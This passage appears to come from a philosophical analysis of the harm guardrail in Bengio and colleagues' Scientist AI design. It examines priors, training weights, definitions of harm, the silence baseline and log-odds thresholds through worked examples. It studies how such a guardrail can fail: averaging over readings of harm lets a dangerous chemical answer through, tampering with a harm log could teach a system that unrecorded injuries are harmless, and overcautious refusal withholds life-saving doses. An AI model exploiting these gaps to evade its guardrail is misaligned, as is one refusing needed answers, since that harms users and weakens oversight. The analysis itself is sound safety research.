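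Self-fulfilling forecasts breach the separation more directly. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer and adjust how much they invest. A probability of 0.1 would be accurate once announced, but so would 0.8 or 0.9. The evidence doesn't determine which to announce, and the 2026 design allows the Scaffold to pick the one with the lowest estimated risk of H. That might be 0.1 if H is heavy losses for investors, because less money would go into the company, but 0.9 if H is mass unemployment in the founder's town. So in such cases the designers' choice of harm can determine which of several accurate probabilities the user sees.

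Other rules would not use H. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the least committal forecast about the future. Heitzig would report a set of probabilities that remains correct however the reader narrows it down. In the startup example, the smallest such set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, while a variant that must include every self-fulfilling probability runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls the choice between the two "a real modelling decision", so a person still has to make it, though it doesn't involve a definition of harm.

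### The prior

Jeffrey left open how evidence fixes a probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to make this a matter of logic, but Jeffrey remarked in a footnote that the difficulty might return in the choice of the function that turns evidence into a degree of confirmation. Carnap himself called that choice a practical decision. The Scientist AI's designers face the same choice when they set its prior.

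Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be broad and "epistemically neutral". But it favours models with short descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are two models of a new chemical, a proportional model in which every dose does some harm and a safe-dose model in which small doses do none. If the safe-dose model takes two more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, the proportional model starts out four times as probable. In a language with a short expression for safe doses, the two might start out equally probable.

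Now suppose these are the only two models and the data favour the safe-dose model by 100 to 1. The proportional model then has a probability of about 0.038 under the first prior and about 0.010 under the second. More data of the same kind would push both probabilities towards zero, but their log-odds would stay 1.39 apart, because Bayes' rule adds the same amount to each.

Designers who favour short descriptions because they think simple theories are more often true are relying on an epistemic value. Other designers might pick the first language because they think missing a poison is worse than banning a harmless chemical. Their choice of prior would depend on a moral judgement, but the numbers would be identical, so an auditor could not tell the two cases apart from the prior alone.

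The test of consequence-invariance would not expose a slanted prior either, since it provides neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. In a footnote to the random-walk example, Bengio and colleagues consider a prior that assigns probability 1 to the system releasing a particular set of self-consistent forecasts. A Predictor that returns those forecasts matches the ideal posterior and passes the test, and it would pass even if the forecasts happened to steer the marker towards position 5. They conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must be sensitive to the prior.

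The choice of prior matters less as data accumulate, for questions that data can settle. But the guardrail must estimate the probability of rare and sometimes unprecedented events, for which the prior matters most. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could sustain a difficult harmful plan, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. This supports their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. But such a prior also gives a low initial probability to elaborate routes to harm, such as an accident with many steps. It gives elaborate routes to benefit an equally low probability, but the release rule counts only harm.

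Designers could reduce their dependence on one prior by using several. Heitzig proposes that the guardrail use a range of harm estimates and check the upper end, so that it could release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. This resembles Betz's retreat to a safer claim. Somebody would still have to choose how much the priors may differ, and with a wide enough range the guardrail would block nearly every answer.

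### The data

Contextualization also hedges claims in the way Betz recommends. When pathologists disagree about a slide, the dataset can record that a named pathologist called it cancerous on a certain date. Hardly anyone would dispute that record, and the Predictor can estimate the probability of cancer from all such records together. Repeating a claim also has somewhat less influence on the estimates. Fornasiere and colleagues expect many flat-Earth pages to give the Predictor more information about the people who make the claim, without necessarily changing its estimate of whether they are right.

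The posterior treats the factual observations in the dataset as certain, so no later evidence can lower their probability. Somebody therefore has to accept them beforehand, and Douglas's argument fully applies to that decision. A thermometer reading is an easy case, but a machine's classification of a liver slide is harder because the machine's makers have already chosen a balance between false alarms and missed cancers. Recording most sources as communication acts limits the problem, and Bengio and colleagues recommend quality checks to catch remaining errors.

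Values also affect which measurements exist. The formal model includes variables for which statements end up in the dataset, so the ideal posterior can reflect how the data were selected. If a tobacco company commissions twenty studies and publishes only the two that found no harm, a Predictor that has learned how such companies publish should give little weight to those two. But it cannot recover the results of studies that nobody ran.

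Suppose researchers test a drug on 10,000 men and 100 women and see no side effects in either group. A Bayesian who treats the groups separately, and starts by considering every rate of side effects equally likely, would estimate the next patient's risk at about 1 in 10,000 for a man and 1 in 100 for a woman. The drug may be equally safe for both, and the estimates differ only because the researchers chose to recruit so few women. If the prior were instead as strong as a record of one side effect in a million earlier patients, both estimates would be about one in a million and would barely reflect how few women were tested.

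Each estimate is correct for its prior and its evidence, and a defender of value-free science could again say that the choice of whom to study came before the science. That choice would still affect people who rely on the estimates. Bengio and colleagues do require informative data, meaning that as the dataset grows without limit, it must come to contain everything that observation could reveal about the right causal model. This condition concerns the long run and doesn't determine whose illnesses researchers study first.

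### Limited compute and the weight on harm

The choice of H affects training through what Bengio and colleagues call safety-query coverage (Requirement 5.17). Training minimises a weighted average of the Predictor's errors over many questions. Safety-relevant questions must receive at least a share τ of the total weight, where the designers choose a positive value for τ. These questions include the guardrail's own questions about the probability of H, and every question whose answer could change that probability. Yet Bengio and colleagues also write that the choice of H "impacts only the deployed Guardrail and our analysis of the system".

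The two passages agree if compute is unlimited, because the loss reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, whatever the weights. When compute is limited, the weights can affect which answers come close. Suppose, for example, that the error on a group of questions is 1/c after c units of compute, and that training divides its compute to minimize the weighted total error.

| Total compute | Weight on harm questions | Error on harm questions | Error on other questions |
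|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.00013 | 0.0004 |

The heavier weight doubles the error on other questions at either compute budget, but with more compute the errors become too small to matter. A real network would also apply what it learned from one question to others, so training on harm might improve some of the other answers. Still, if one group of designers defined H as an attack with a virus and another defined it as severe harm to the users of a chatbot, the first Predictor might be better at virology and the second better at psychiatry. The statement about H is therefore true of the posterior that the Predictor approximates, but too strong for a Predictor trained with finite compute.

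The extra weight on questions about harm applies to whole questions, whereas the double weight that gives a classifier a preference in Fornasiere and colleagues' example applies to only one answer. Suppose the posterior probability of rain is 0.3. Ordinary training picks the forecast q that minimises −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is q = 0.3. Doubling the weight of the whole question doubles both terms, so the minimum stays at 0.3. If only "rain" gets double weight, only the first term doubles, and the minimum moves to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. This doubles the forecast odds of rain, and no amount of compute would correct the error.

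As a further safeguard, two questions that differ only by a permitted relabelling of future events are required to have the same weight. Training also rewards accuracy about H without favouring high or low estimates. So the extra weight does not give the Predictor a preference for or against harm.

The contrast is less sharp when a network is too small to represent every answer. Suppose a network has to give a single answer to two questions whose posteriors are 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, it gives 0.4. With 90% of the weight on the first question, it gives 0.24, so the answer to the second question has fallen because the designers cared more about the first. A large network would rarely have to compromise this crudely, but a definition of harm could still unintentionally push unrelated estimates up or down. The size of such effects is unknown, since Bengio and colleagues leave the measurement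 of errors from limited computation to future work.

Dropping the requirement would be worse. A Predictor that had learned chemistry well but nothing about H might put the probability of H at 0.5 whether or not the system released an answer. The log-odds would then not rise, and the guardrail would release accurate recipes for poisons. An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests that starting a network with estimates near 0.5 favours safety, because a dangerous error would require a very low estimate of harm. That would hold for a cutoff on the absolute probability of harm, but the current rule compares two estimates and would allow an answer if ignorance left both at 0.5.

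The extra weight is there because some mistakes are worse than others, which is the reason Rudner gave for testing drugs more carefully than belt buckles. It also fits the limited role Douglas allows values, since the designers' concern about H affects how much effort goes into an estimate but does not count as evidence for it. Jeffrey's scientist could leave the physician and the vet to weigh the consequences of error, but a developer with a fixed budget has to decide whose questions deserve the most accurate answers.

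Rudner's remedy was for scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, which he argued would make science more objective. Bengio and colleagues hold the Scaffold to a similar standard by requiring explicit, audited criteria for every selection it makes. They set no such rule for τ or the mix of training questions, and an auditor who read only the guardrail's code would miss H's influence on both.

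## Defining harm

An auditor who reads H in the guardrail's code still has to decide whether it describes the right event, which Bengio and colleagues leave open in the 2026 paper. Their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare does not cover every choice of H. For example, if H is a single patient's death from a wrong dose, one error by the Predictor might be enough to cause it.

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues cited two recent formal definitions of harm but committed to neither, because their bounds needed only a yes-or-no event. Someone still has to choose which event counts as harm, and philosophers have not agreed on what harm is.

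### Three accounts of harm

The most widely held account, the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened. An event is overall harmful for someone if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur (Hanna, *Harm*, 2015). The temporal account compares people with their own earlier condition, so harm is a loss of well-being. The non-comparative account counts any sufficiently bad state, such as severe pain or a life below a decent level, as a harm regardless of the alternatives.

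Three cases distinguish the accounts. In the first, from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), a military drone mistakenly bombs a camp of refugees, all of whom rebels in a nearby camp were about to kill. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause of death takes effect before another can. In the second, a woman wins two concert tickets and doesn't offer the spare one to her neighbour, who would have enjoyed the concert. In the third, a healthy volunteer agrees to an experimental operation with a 10% risk of paralysis and ends up paralysed.

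| Account | Drone | Spare ticket | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No harm, since the refugees would have died anyway | Harm, if keeping the ticket counts as an event | Harm |
| Temporal | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Non-comparative | Harm only if being dead is a bad state | No harm | Harm |

The counterfactual account gives the wrong result for the drone and probably for the ticket. The temporal account does well in these cases, but it wrongly counts a drug that slows an incurable disease as harmful, because patients end up worse off than they were before they took it. The non-comparative account does not count the theft of half a rich person's fortune as a harm. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* therefore combines the temporal and non-comparative accounts, defining harm as either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being.

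None of the accounts mentions consent. Many people would say the surgeon harmed the volunteer without wronging him. Designers who want the guardrail to distinguish harming from wronging have to include consent in H, either explicitly or through a word such as "wrongful".

The counterfactual account still has defenders. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) responds to five serious objections, including that the account makes it hard to see how someone could harm a person while benefiting them. But Ben Bradley, in a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions.

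The guardrail's rule combines parts of two of these accounts. H describes a bad outcome without comparing it to anything, as in the non-comparative account, and the rule then compares the probability of H with and without the answer. This avoids the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how a policy can harm people who would never have been born without it (Gardner, 2014). If H is "heatwaves kill more than 1,000 people in 2100", it doesn't matter who those people are or whether a different policy would have led to other people being born.

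The mixture doesn't avoid pre-emption. Suppose the drone's operator asks the oracle whether the refugees are in the eastern camp, and the rebels are almost certain to attack. If H is "the refugees die this week", its probability might be 0.99 whether or not the system answers. Answering then doesn't raise the probability of H, so the guardrail lets the system help the operator find the refugees. Designers could fix this by specifying the killer in H, as in "the person who asked kills the refugees", but they would have to think of the case beforehand.

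### Two formal definitions

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the counterfactual account into a measure. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

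To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with the outcome of a default action, here no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, since half of the 20% it kills would have survived, and a benefit of 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Subtracting a penalty of λ times the harm makes the agent prefer Treatment 1 for any positive λ.

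The release rule can't make this distinction if H is simply "the patient dies". Either treatment lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.2, so the guardrail would pass an answer supporting either. The designers could instead define H as "a patient dies who would have lived if the system had stayed silent". This event is impossible if the system stays silent, so the rule uses the floor ε as its probability. With ε at one in a million and α at 0.1, the guardrail would withhold any answer with more than about a 1.1-in-a-million chance of causing such a death. That blocks Treatment 2, along with nearly all useful medical advice. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by weighing harm against benefit, which the release rule doesn't do.

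Harm under their definition is also harder to estimate from data. A clinical trial shows how many patients died in each group, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. If Treatment 2 killed only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway, its harm would be 0, and if it killed only patients who would have recovered, its harm would be 0.2. The death rates are identical in both cases, so an estimate of the harm has to rely on a causal model of how the treatment works. The Scientist AI is supposed to learn such models, but when several fit the data equally well, its estimate will depend on its prior.

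Beckers and colleagues handle the drone case with a more refined test of causation. They imagine that the drone had not dropped its bomb, while holding some other facts as they actually were, including the fact that the rebels never attacked because the refugees were already dead. With that fact fixed and the bomb removed, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths even though they would have died anyway.

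Under their definition, an event harms someone when it causes the utility of the outcome to fall below a default level, so causing a bad outcome isn't enough. The person applying the definition has to supply the default. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the approach to measuring how much harm occurred.

People can disagree about the default. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital's AI reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the AI was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, like the disagreement over whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient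 in great pain has harmed that patient. They call it a feature of their definition that it allows such disagreement. The definition makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't determine which default is right.

### Silence as the default

The release rule has a built-in default, the abstention baseline. Richens and colleagues would let the default vary with the question, using a placebo to judge a drug and standard clinical practice to judge negligence. Beckers and colleagues show how much can depend on the default with the example of a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Compared with doing nothing, steering into the fence spared Bob a much worse injury. But Bob compares the result with what he thinks he could have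 done if the car had alerted him.

When a system must either answer or stay silent, silence is often the sensible comparison. Suppose a doctor at a remote clinic asks whether a certain dose will stop a child's seizures, and H is "the child dies within a day". Until last year the clinic could phone a pharmacist, but the hospital closed that line when it bought the AI.

| What happens | Probability of H | Log-odds of H |
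|---|---|---|
| The system answers | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| The system stays silent | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| The pharmacist answers (no longer possible) | 0.02 | −3.89 |

The answer lowers the risk compared with silence, so a guardrail that uses silence as its baseline releases it. If the baseline is the pharmacist instead, the answer raises the risk by 0.95 in log-odds, and a guardrail with an α of 0.1 would withhold the dose and leave the child with a 30% risk of death. The pharmacist is the right comparison for judging the hospital's decision to close the line, but is no longer an option for the system.

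A guardrail can cause more harm than it prevents when H excludes the harm of not answering. Suppose H is a deliberate poisoning, and publishing the dose raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.00012. The log-odds rise by about 0.18, and the guardrail withholds the dose. Withholding it raises the child's risk of death by 25 percentage points, which is 12,500 times the increase in poisoning risk that the refusal prevents. The guardrail doesn't count this risk because the child's death is not part of H. If the designers had defined H as a death from either cause, the answer would have lowered the probability of H, and the guardrail would have allowed it.

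The system threshold has the same bias. A system that never answers adds no risk of H by definition, so it meets every value of A_safe, however many patients die because they didn't get a dose. On the counterfactual account, its failure to answer can harm those patients. Beckers and colleagues also accept that a failure to act can be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. If the hospital has told its doctors to rely on the system, a failure to answer resembles that broken promise, but the release rule doesn't take such promises into account.

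Bengio and colleagues limit their rule to contexts where withholding is the conservative option, and they require a conservative default action or policy where the guardrail supervises an AI agent. The clinic case is clearly outside that scope. But a general-purpose oracle would receive the weather question and the seizure question through the same channel, and somebody would have to sort them by deciding which losses from withholding an answer are serious enough to matter. That is another judgement about harm. Setting α low to allow for errors in the estimates is also less cautious than it seems in the clinic case, because a mistaken refusal there can be fatal.

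Philosophers disagree about whether any baseline is correct in general. Alastair Norcross argues that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative the context makes relevant. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him, while Carlson argues that appealing to context does not resolve the counterfactual account's conflict with the moral relevance of harm. If Norcross is right, designers can reasonably adopt silence as their baseline in some settings, but they should then explain to users that "no added harm" means no more harm than if the oracle had stayed silent.

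### Descriptive and evaluative definitions

Even with the baseline settled, designers have to decide whether to use descriptive or evaluative terms in H. Laws often mix the two. The European Union's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. "Death" is descriptive, since doctors can usually apply it without deciding what matters in life, but "serious harm" is at least partly evaluative.

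A descriptive H might be "an outbreak kills more than 1,000 people within a year". Evidence can settle whether that happened, so people can judge the Predictor's forecasts of it as they would any other forecasts. Bradley recommended this sort of well-behaved notion. But no evidence about outbreaks could determine whether the designers should choose 1,000 deaths over 900, or count deaths and leave out blindness. If an attack blinded 50,000 people and killed none, H would remain false.

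An evaluative H, such as "someone suffers a wrongful injury", would cover the blindness, could account for consent, and might even handle the drone. But the Predictor may not be able to estimate its probability, because the design assigns probabilities only to statements that are true or false.

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contextualization must assume either that moral claims have truth values or that they have none. They answer that the dataset records such claims as communication acts. Philosophers who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" is true or false can still agree that a particular person said it. Bengio and colleagues add that, to the extent that moral claims do have truth values, a Scientist AI is no more guaranteed to converge on the moral truth than human scientists are. Their accuracy argument therefore covers only determinate claims.

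This is a good reply about the training data, but it doesn't apply to the guardrail, which depends on whether a wrongful injury will occur, not whether somebody will call it wrongful. If "wrongful" adds nothing that could be true or false, H isn't a valid statement and there is no probability to estimate. If it does add something true or false, the Predictor can return a number, but the accuracy argument gives no assurance that the number is right.

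The same philosophical choice arises in training. Whenever a record contains an asserted claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its possible explanations. "Red is the best color" is exempt because the paper treats it as an expression of preference. Engineers building the contextualization system would have to decide whether "torture is wrong" is a claim, like a statement about the shape of the Earth, or a preference, like the statement about red. LawZero's design principle is that scientific theories aim to "describe what is, as opposed to prescribe what ought to be", but an evaluative H would require the Predictor to do something closer to prescribing.

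Designers could try to turn an evaluative definition into a descriptive one by specifying who decides what counts as harm. "Most members of this panel of twelve doctors would call the injury serious" is a prediction about twelve people, which evidence can support or undermine. But someone has to choose the panel, and the guardrail would miss any harms the panel misses. A panel of American judges in 1850, for example, would have found many injuries to enslaved people lawful.

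Many practical definitions lie between the two kinds. One example in the 2026 paper is the system having taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Deciding what counts as "meaningfully" takes judgement, even if it is a matter of fact whether the system copied itself to an outside server. Designers who want the guardrail to benefit from the Predictor's accuracy have good reason to choose a definition near the descriptive end. They then have to defend their choice of event openly and accept that it will leave out some things they care about.

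### Learning harm from data

Developers may not need to write a definition of harm. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues said that developers need not write down a safety constraint if they construct a process that generates data about harm, but they left constructing it to future work.

Suppose two groups of people label the same 100 cases in which a doctor ended a dying patient's life at the patient's request. The first group labels 80 of them as harmful, and the second labels 10. A system trained on the first group's labels would put the probability of harm in the next such case at about 0.8, and one trained on the second group's at about 0.1. A system trained on both sets would put it at about 0.45. The medical facts are the same for all three systems, so whoever recruits the labellers makes the choice about what counts as harm that would otherwise be made in wording H.

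A harm-recording process can also break down. Suppose a hospital ward logs every injury to a patient until a manager tells the staff to stop. A system learning from the log could have two theories of what an entry means, either that an injury occurred or only that somebody recorded one. While the log is accurate, both theories predict the same entries, so no amount of data can favour either. Once the staff stop logging, the data favour the second theory. If each missing entry is ten times as likely under that theory, two missing entries turn even odds into 100 to 1. The system would then learn, with growing confidence, that unrecorded injuries are harmless.

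The 2024 paper proposes keeping both theories in consideration from the start. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the theory about real injuries, a cautious guardrail can try to block the first act of tampering. This protects the record, but only if someone has defined tampering as harm.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio opposed asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit them, learning accidental features instead of the concept. He proposed that the AI consider every plausible interpretation of harm across human culture. People might first clarify the kind of harm they care about, for instance through a democratic process or by pointing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he added that labelling enough situations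 by hand seems impractical.

Using the whole of culture avoids dependence on a few labellers. It also gives some protection against overlooking harms, since the AI could draw on any human theory that predicts danger and discard those that conflict with the data. Discarding works well for conspiracy theories about vaccines, whose predictions fail. But people can disagree about whether helping a dying patient to die is a harm or a mercy while agreeing on everything that will happen to the patient. No amount of medical data will rule out either view, and the guardrail has to handle both.

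### Combining several readings

All three versions of Bengio and his colleagues' design keep several readings of harm, though they combine them in different ways. They keep several because a guardrail that uses only one reading can be confidently wrong about what its designers meant. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and his colleagues write that it appears impossible to state formally the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They compare the task to drafting laws without loopholes.

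Suppose a user asks whether a speculative investment will triple in value within a year. The Predictor's answer is 0.4, and the user might stake everything on the investment. The designers defined H as "the user suffers a serious injury". The Predictor gives a weight of 0.6 to the reading that only physical injuries count, 0.3 to the reading that psychological injuries count too, and 0.1 to the reading that any lasting setback counts, including losing one's savings. If the system releases its answer, the probability of H is 0.001 on the physical reading, 0.01 on the psychological reading and 0.5 on the broad one. Let the limit be 0.1 for now.

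| Version | How it combines the readings | Probability of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Highest figure from any sufficiently plausible theory | 0.5 | Withhold |
| 2025 | Probability of violating at least one plausible reading | 0.5 | Withhold |
| 2026 | Average, weighted by plausibility | 0.054 | Release |

The average is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0536. Nearly all of it comes from the broad reading, but that reading's low weight keeps the total under the limit.

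The 2024 result depends on what "sufficiently plausible" means. The paper's search covers whole theories of the world, which in this example differ only in what they count as harm. One of its rules keeps a theory if its weight is at least a chosen share of the combined weight of that theory and all the more plausible ones. The psychological reading has 0.3 out of 0.9, or a third, and the broad reading has 0.1 out of 1. With a required share of 0.05, all the readings stay and the highest probability of harm is 0.5. Raising the required share to 0.2 removes the broad reading, so the highest probability falls to 0.01 and the guardrail releases the answer. To be 95% sure of never dropping the true theory, designers must set the required share below 0.05 times that theory's prior probability, which means below 0.005 for a theory with a prior of 0.1.

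The 2025 rule gives the same result as the highest figure here only because each broader reading includes the narrower ones. When no two readings can be violated at once, their probabilities of violation add up. With ten plausible readings, each violated with probability 0.02, the chance of violating at least one is 0.2. The 2025 rule would then withhold the answer, although both the highest figure and the average are 0.02. A designer could make that guardrail stricter by thinking of more readings.

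A fixed limit of 0.1 makes the versions easy to compare, but the actual 2026 rule measures the rise in log-odds above the abstention baseline, which can reverse the outcome. If the user would probably leave the savings alone without an answer, the broad reading might give H a probability of 0.1 under silence, with the other two unchanged. The average under silence is then 0.0136, and releasing the answer raises its log-odds by 1.41, far above an α of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues expect this, writing that a hazardous reading pushes the rule towards withholding "on its own". But if the user is likely to gamble anyway, so that the broad reading gives 0.47 under silence, the log-odds of the average rise by only 0.06 and the guardrail releases the answer. On the broad reading alone, the rise would have been 0.12, which is above α.

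Averaging can even hide a danger that is obvious on the most plausible reading, so adding a broader reading of harm can make the guardrail less cautious about injuries. Suppose the physical reading has a weight of 0.9, and an answer about mixing household chemicals raises the probability of a serious physical injury from one in a million to one in ten thousand. On that reading alone, the log-odds rise by 4.6, and any sensible guardrail would withhold the answer. The broad reading has a weight of 0.1. Because lasting setbacks are common, the probability of H on this reading is about 0.5 whether or not the system answers. The average then moves from 0.0500 to 0.0501, a rise in log-odds of about 0.002, and the guardrail lets the answer through.

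Designers could prevent this by calculating the rise separately for each plausible reading and withholding the answer if any of them reaches α. That would bring back the earlier versions' problem, in which one eccentric reading can block a harmless answer. The 2024 paper lists such overcaution as an open problem, because harmless actions may still count as harmful under some simple theories however large the dataset becomes. It suggests letting the AI learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and somebody would have to choose the mentor.

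The three rules also leave open what the weights measure. In the 2026 paper, a Predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out, so the weights concern what the designers meant. For example, if the designers wrote in their notes that financial losses do not count, the weight on the broad reading should fall almost to zero, and all three rules would allow the investment forecast at a limit of 0.1. A user who lost everything might still think that the designers should have counted financial ruin. Hedging over readings protects users when the designers' meaning is misread, but not when the designers left out a harm that matters.

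## What a probability threshold commits its designers to

Designers who agree on H still have to decide how much extra risk of H an answer is worth. Better data about H cannot settle this, because it also depends on how bad H would be compared with what users lose when the system does not answer.

### The exchange rate behind a limit

Suppose an answer brings a benefit b and adds d to the probability of H. If H happens, it causes a loss L, measured in the same units as b. The expected loss from releasing the answer is d × L, so releasing it is worthwhile when b is larger than d × L, or

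d < b / L

With b = 1 and L = 1,000, the break-even point is 0.001. An answer that adds 0.0004 to the probability of H is worth releasing because its expected loss, 0.4, is less than b. If it added 0.002 instead, the expected loss would be 2 and the answer would not be worth releasing.

The formula also works in reverse. Designers who withhold every answer that adds 0.001 or more to the probability of H are acting as if H were 1,000 times as bad as losing an answer. Even if they picked 0.001 because it is a round number or copied it from another system, users get the same refusals as if the designers had weighed the two losses and arrived at 1,000.

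Suppose a farmer asks whether a mixture of two pesticides will stop a swarm of locusts, and H is a fatal poisoning on a farm. Two designers accept the Predictor's estimate that answering adds 0.0001 to the probability of H. The first sets L at 1,000, so the expected loss is 0.1, and wants to release the answer. The second sets L at 100,000, so the expected loss is 10, and wants to withhold it. They agree on every probability, so no experiment with pesticides would settle their disagreement. Both would release an answer that added less than 0.00001 to the probability of H and withhold one that added more than 0.001. Between those figures they disagree, so whether the system releases or withholds the answer, it implements one designer's judgment over the other's.

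A single limit also treats all answers as equally useful, because the release rule has no term for benefit. Suppose L is 1,000 and the answer is worth 50 to the farmer, who could lose a harvest, but only 0.01 to a student who wants it for homework. The break-even probabilities are 0.05 and 0.00001, so any limit between them is too strict for the farmer and too lax for the student. Bengio and colleagues mention schedules that would change α during deployment, but to control accumulated risk rather than to account for benefits.

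Some designs set L explicitly. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) consider an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they make it believe that rewards could fall as low as −L, a large negative number. Once the agent has seen consistently high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that could plausibly lead to −L. A safe mentor takes over whenever the predicted value drops below a fixed threshold.

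For example, suppose a familiar plan brings a reward of 0.9, while a new plan brings 1 if it works and −L if it fails. The new plan is better only if its probability of failure is below 0.1/(L + 1), or about 0.0001 when L is 1,000. Anyone who thinks this agent is too cautious can dispute the value of L directly. A critic of the Scientist AI's guardrail would first have to work out L from α, and the result changes from one question to the next.

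### What the log-odds scale does to the exchange rate

The added probability that α allows depends on the background risk, which is the probability of H if the system abstains. An α of 0.69 lets an answer almost double the odds of H. If the background risk is p, doubling the odds adds p(1 − p)/(1 + p) to the probability. The last column of the table below gives the loss at which an answer with a benefit of 1 breaks even.

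| Background risk | Risk after the odds double | Added probability | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.082 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 200 |

The same α allows about 80,000 times as much added probability when the background risk is 10% as when it is one in a million. To keep L at 1,000 in both cases, the designers would have to set α at about 6.9 for the rare harm and 0.011 for the common one.

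A varying exchange rate could be reasonable if rarer harms are worse. An engineered pandemic is both less likely and more deadly than a bad flu season, and designers might want a much stricter limit for it. But the background risk of the same harm can also change. Suppose H is an outbreak of a laboratory-made virus, and careless use of other companies' AI systems raises its background risk from one in a million to 10%. The outbreak would be as deadly as before, yet each answer could now add 80,000 times as much to its probability. As the background risk rises further, the limit keeps loosening until the risk reaches about 41%, then tightens.

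Absolute risk is the better measure when people trust the estimates and want to prevent as many injuries as possible. Suppose one answer raises a user's risk of going blind from one in a million to three in a million, and another answer raises another user's risk of going blind from 10% to 15%. The log-odds rise by 1.10 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. With α at 0.69, the guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second, although the second adds 25,000 times as much risk.

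Relative risk has an advantage when the estimates are poor, because an error that affects both estimates equally almost cancels out. If the Predictor overestimates every probability in the first case by a factor of ten, the risk appears to rise from 10 to 30 in a million. The added probability is then ten times too high, but the log-odds still rise by 1.10. An absolute limit could also let through answers that make a rare catastrophe many times as likely.

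Bengio and colleagues point out that their rule also, conveniently, requires no assumption about the absolute level of background risk, so the designers never have to decide what L should be at each level. Users still face the exchange rates in the table, even if nobody chose them. Designers could instead set both kinds of limit and withhold any answer that reached either one. That would block both answers about blindness if the absolute limit were 0.01, but the designers would then have to justify two numbers.

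### Deaths and rewards in the slot-machine experiment

In the slot-machine experiment, Bengio and colleagues made safety and reward conflict. For each of the ten arms, ten features were randomly present or absent, and the player could see which. A hidden list, also drawn at random, determined which features added to the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of listed features it had, and each reward varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The player started by considering all 1,024 possible lists equally likely, updated these beliefs after each turn, and favoured arms that seemed to give high rewards.

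Since the machine exploded when a reward was too high, the arms with the highest rewards were also the most likely to kill the player. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety. They compared four guardrails, running 10,000 games for each setting. Each guardrail rejected an arm when its estimate of the arm's risk exceeded a cutoff, C. The game ended if a guardrail rejected every arm.

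| Guardrail | Estimate of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | The actual risk, which no real guardrail would know | Almost no deaths at strict cutoffs, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | The average over all lists, weighted by plausibility | No deaths at strict cutoffs, frequent deaths at looser ones, generally less reward than with the true probabilities |
| Worst plausible list | The highest risk under any sufficiently plausible list | Depends on how plausible a list has to be |
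| Single cautious list | The risk under the list that scores highest on plausibility times risk | Few deaths and little reward |

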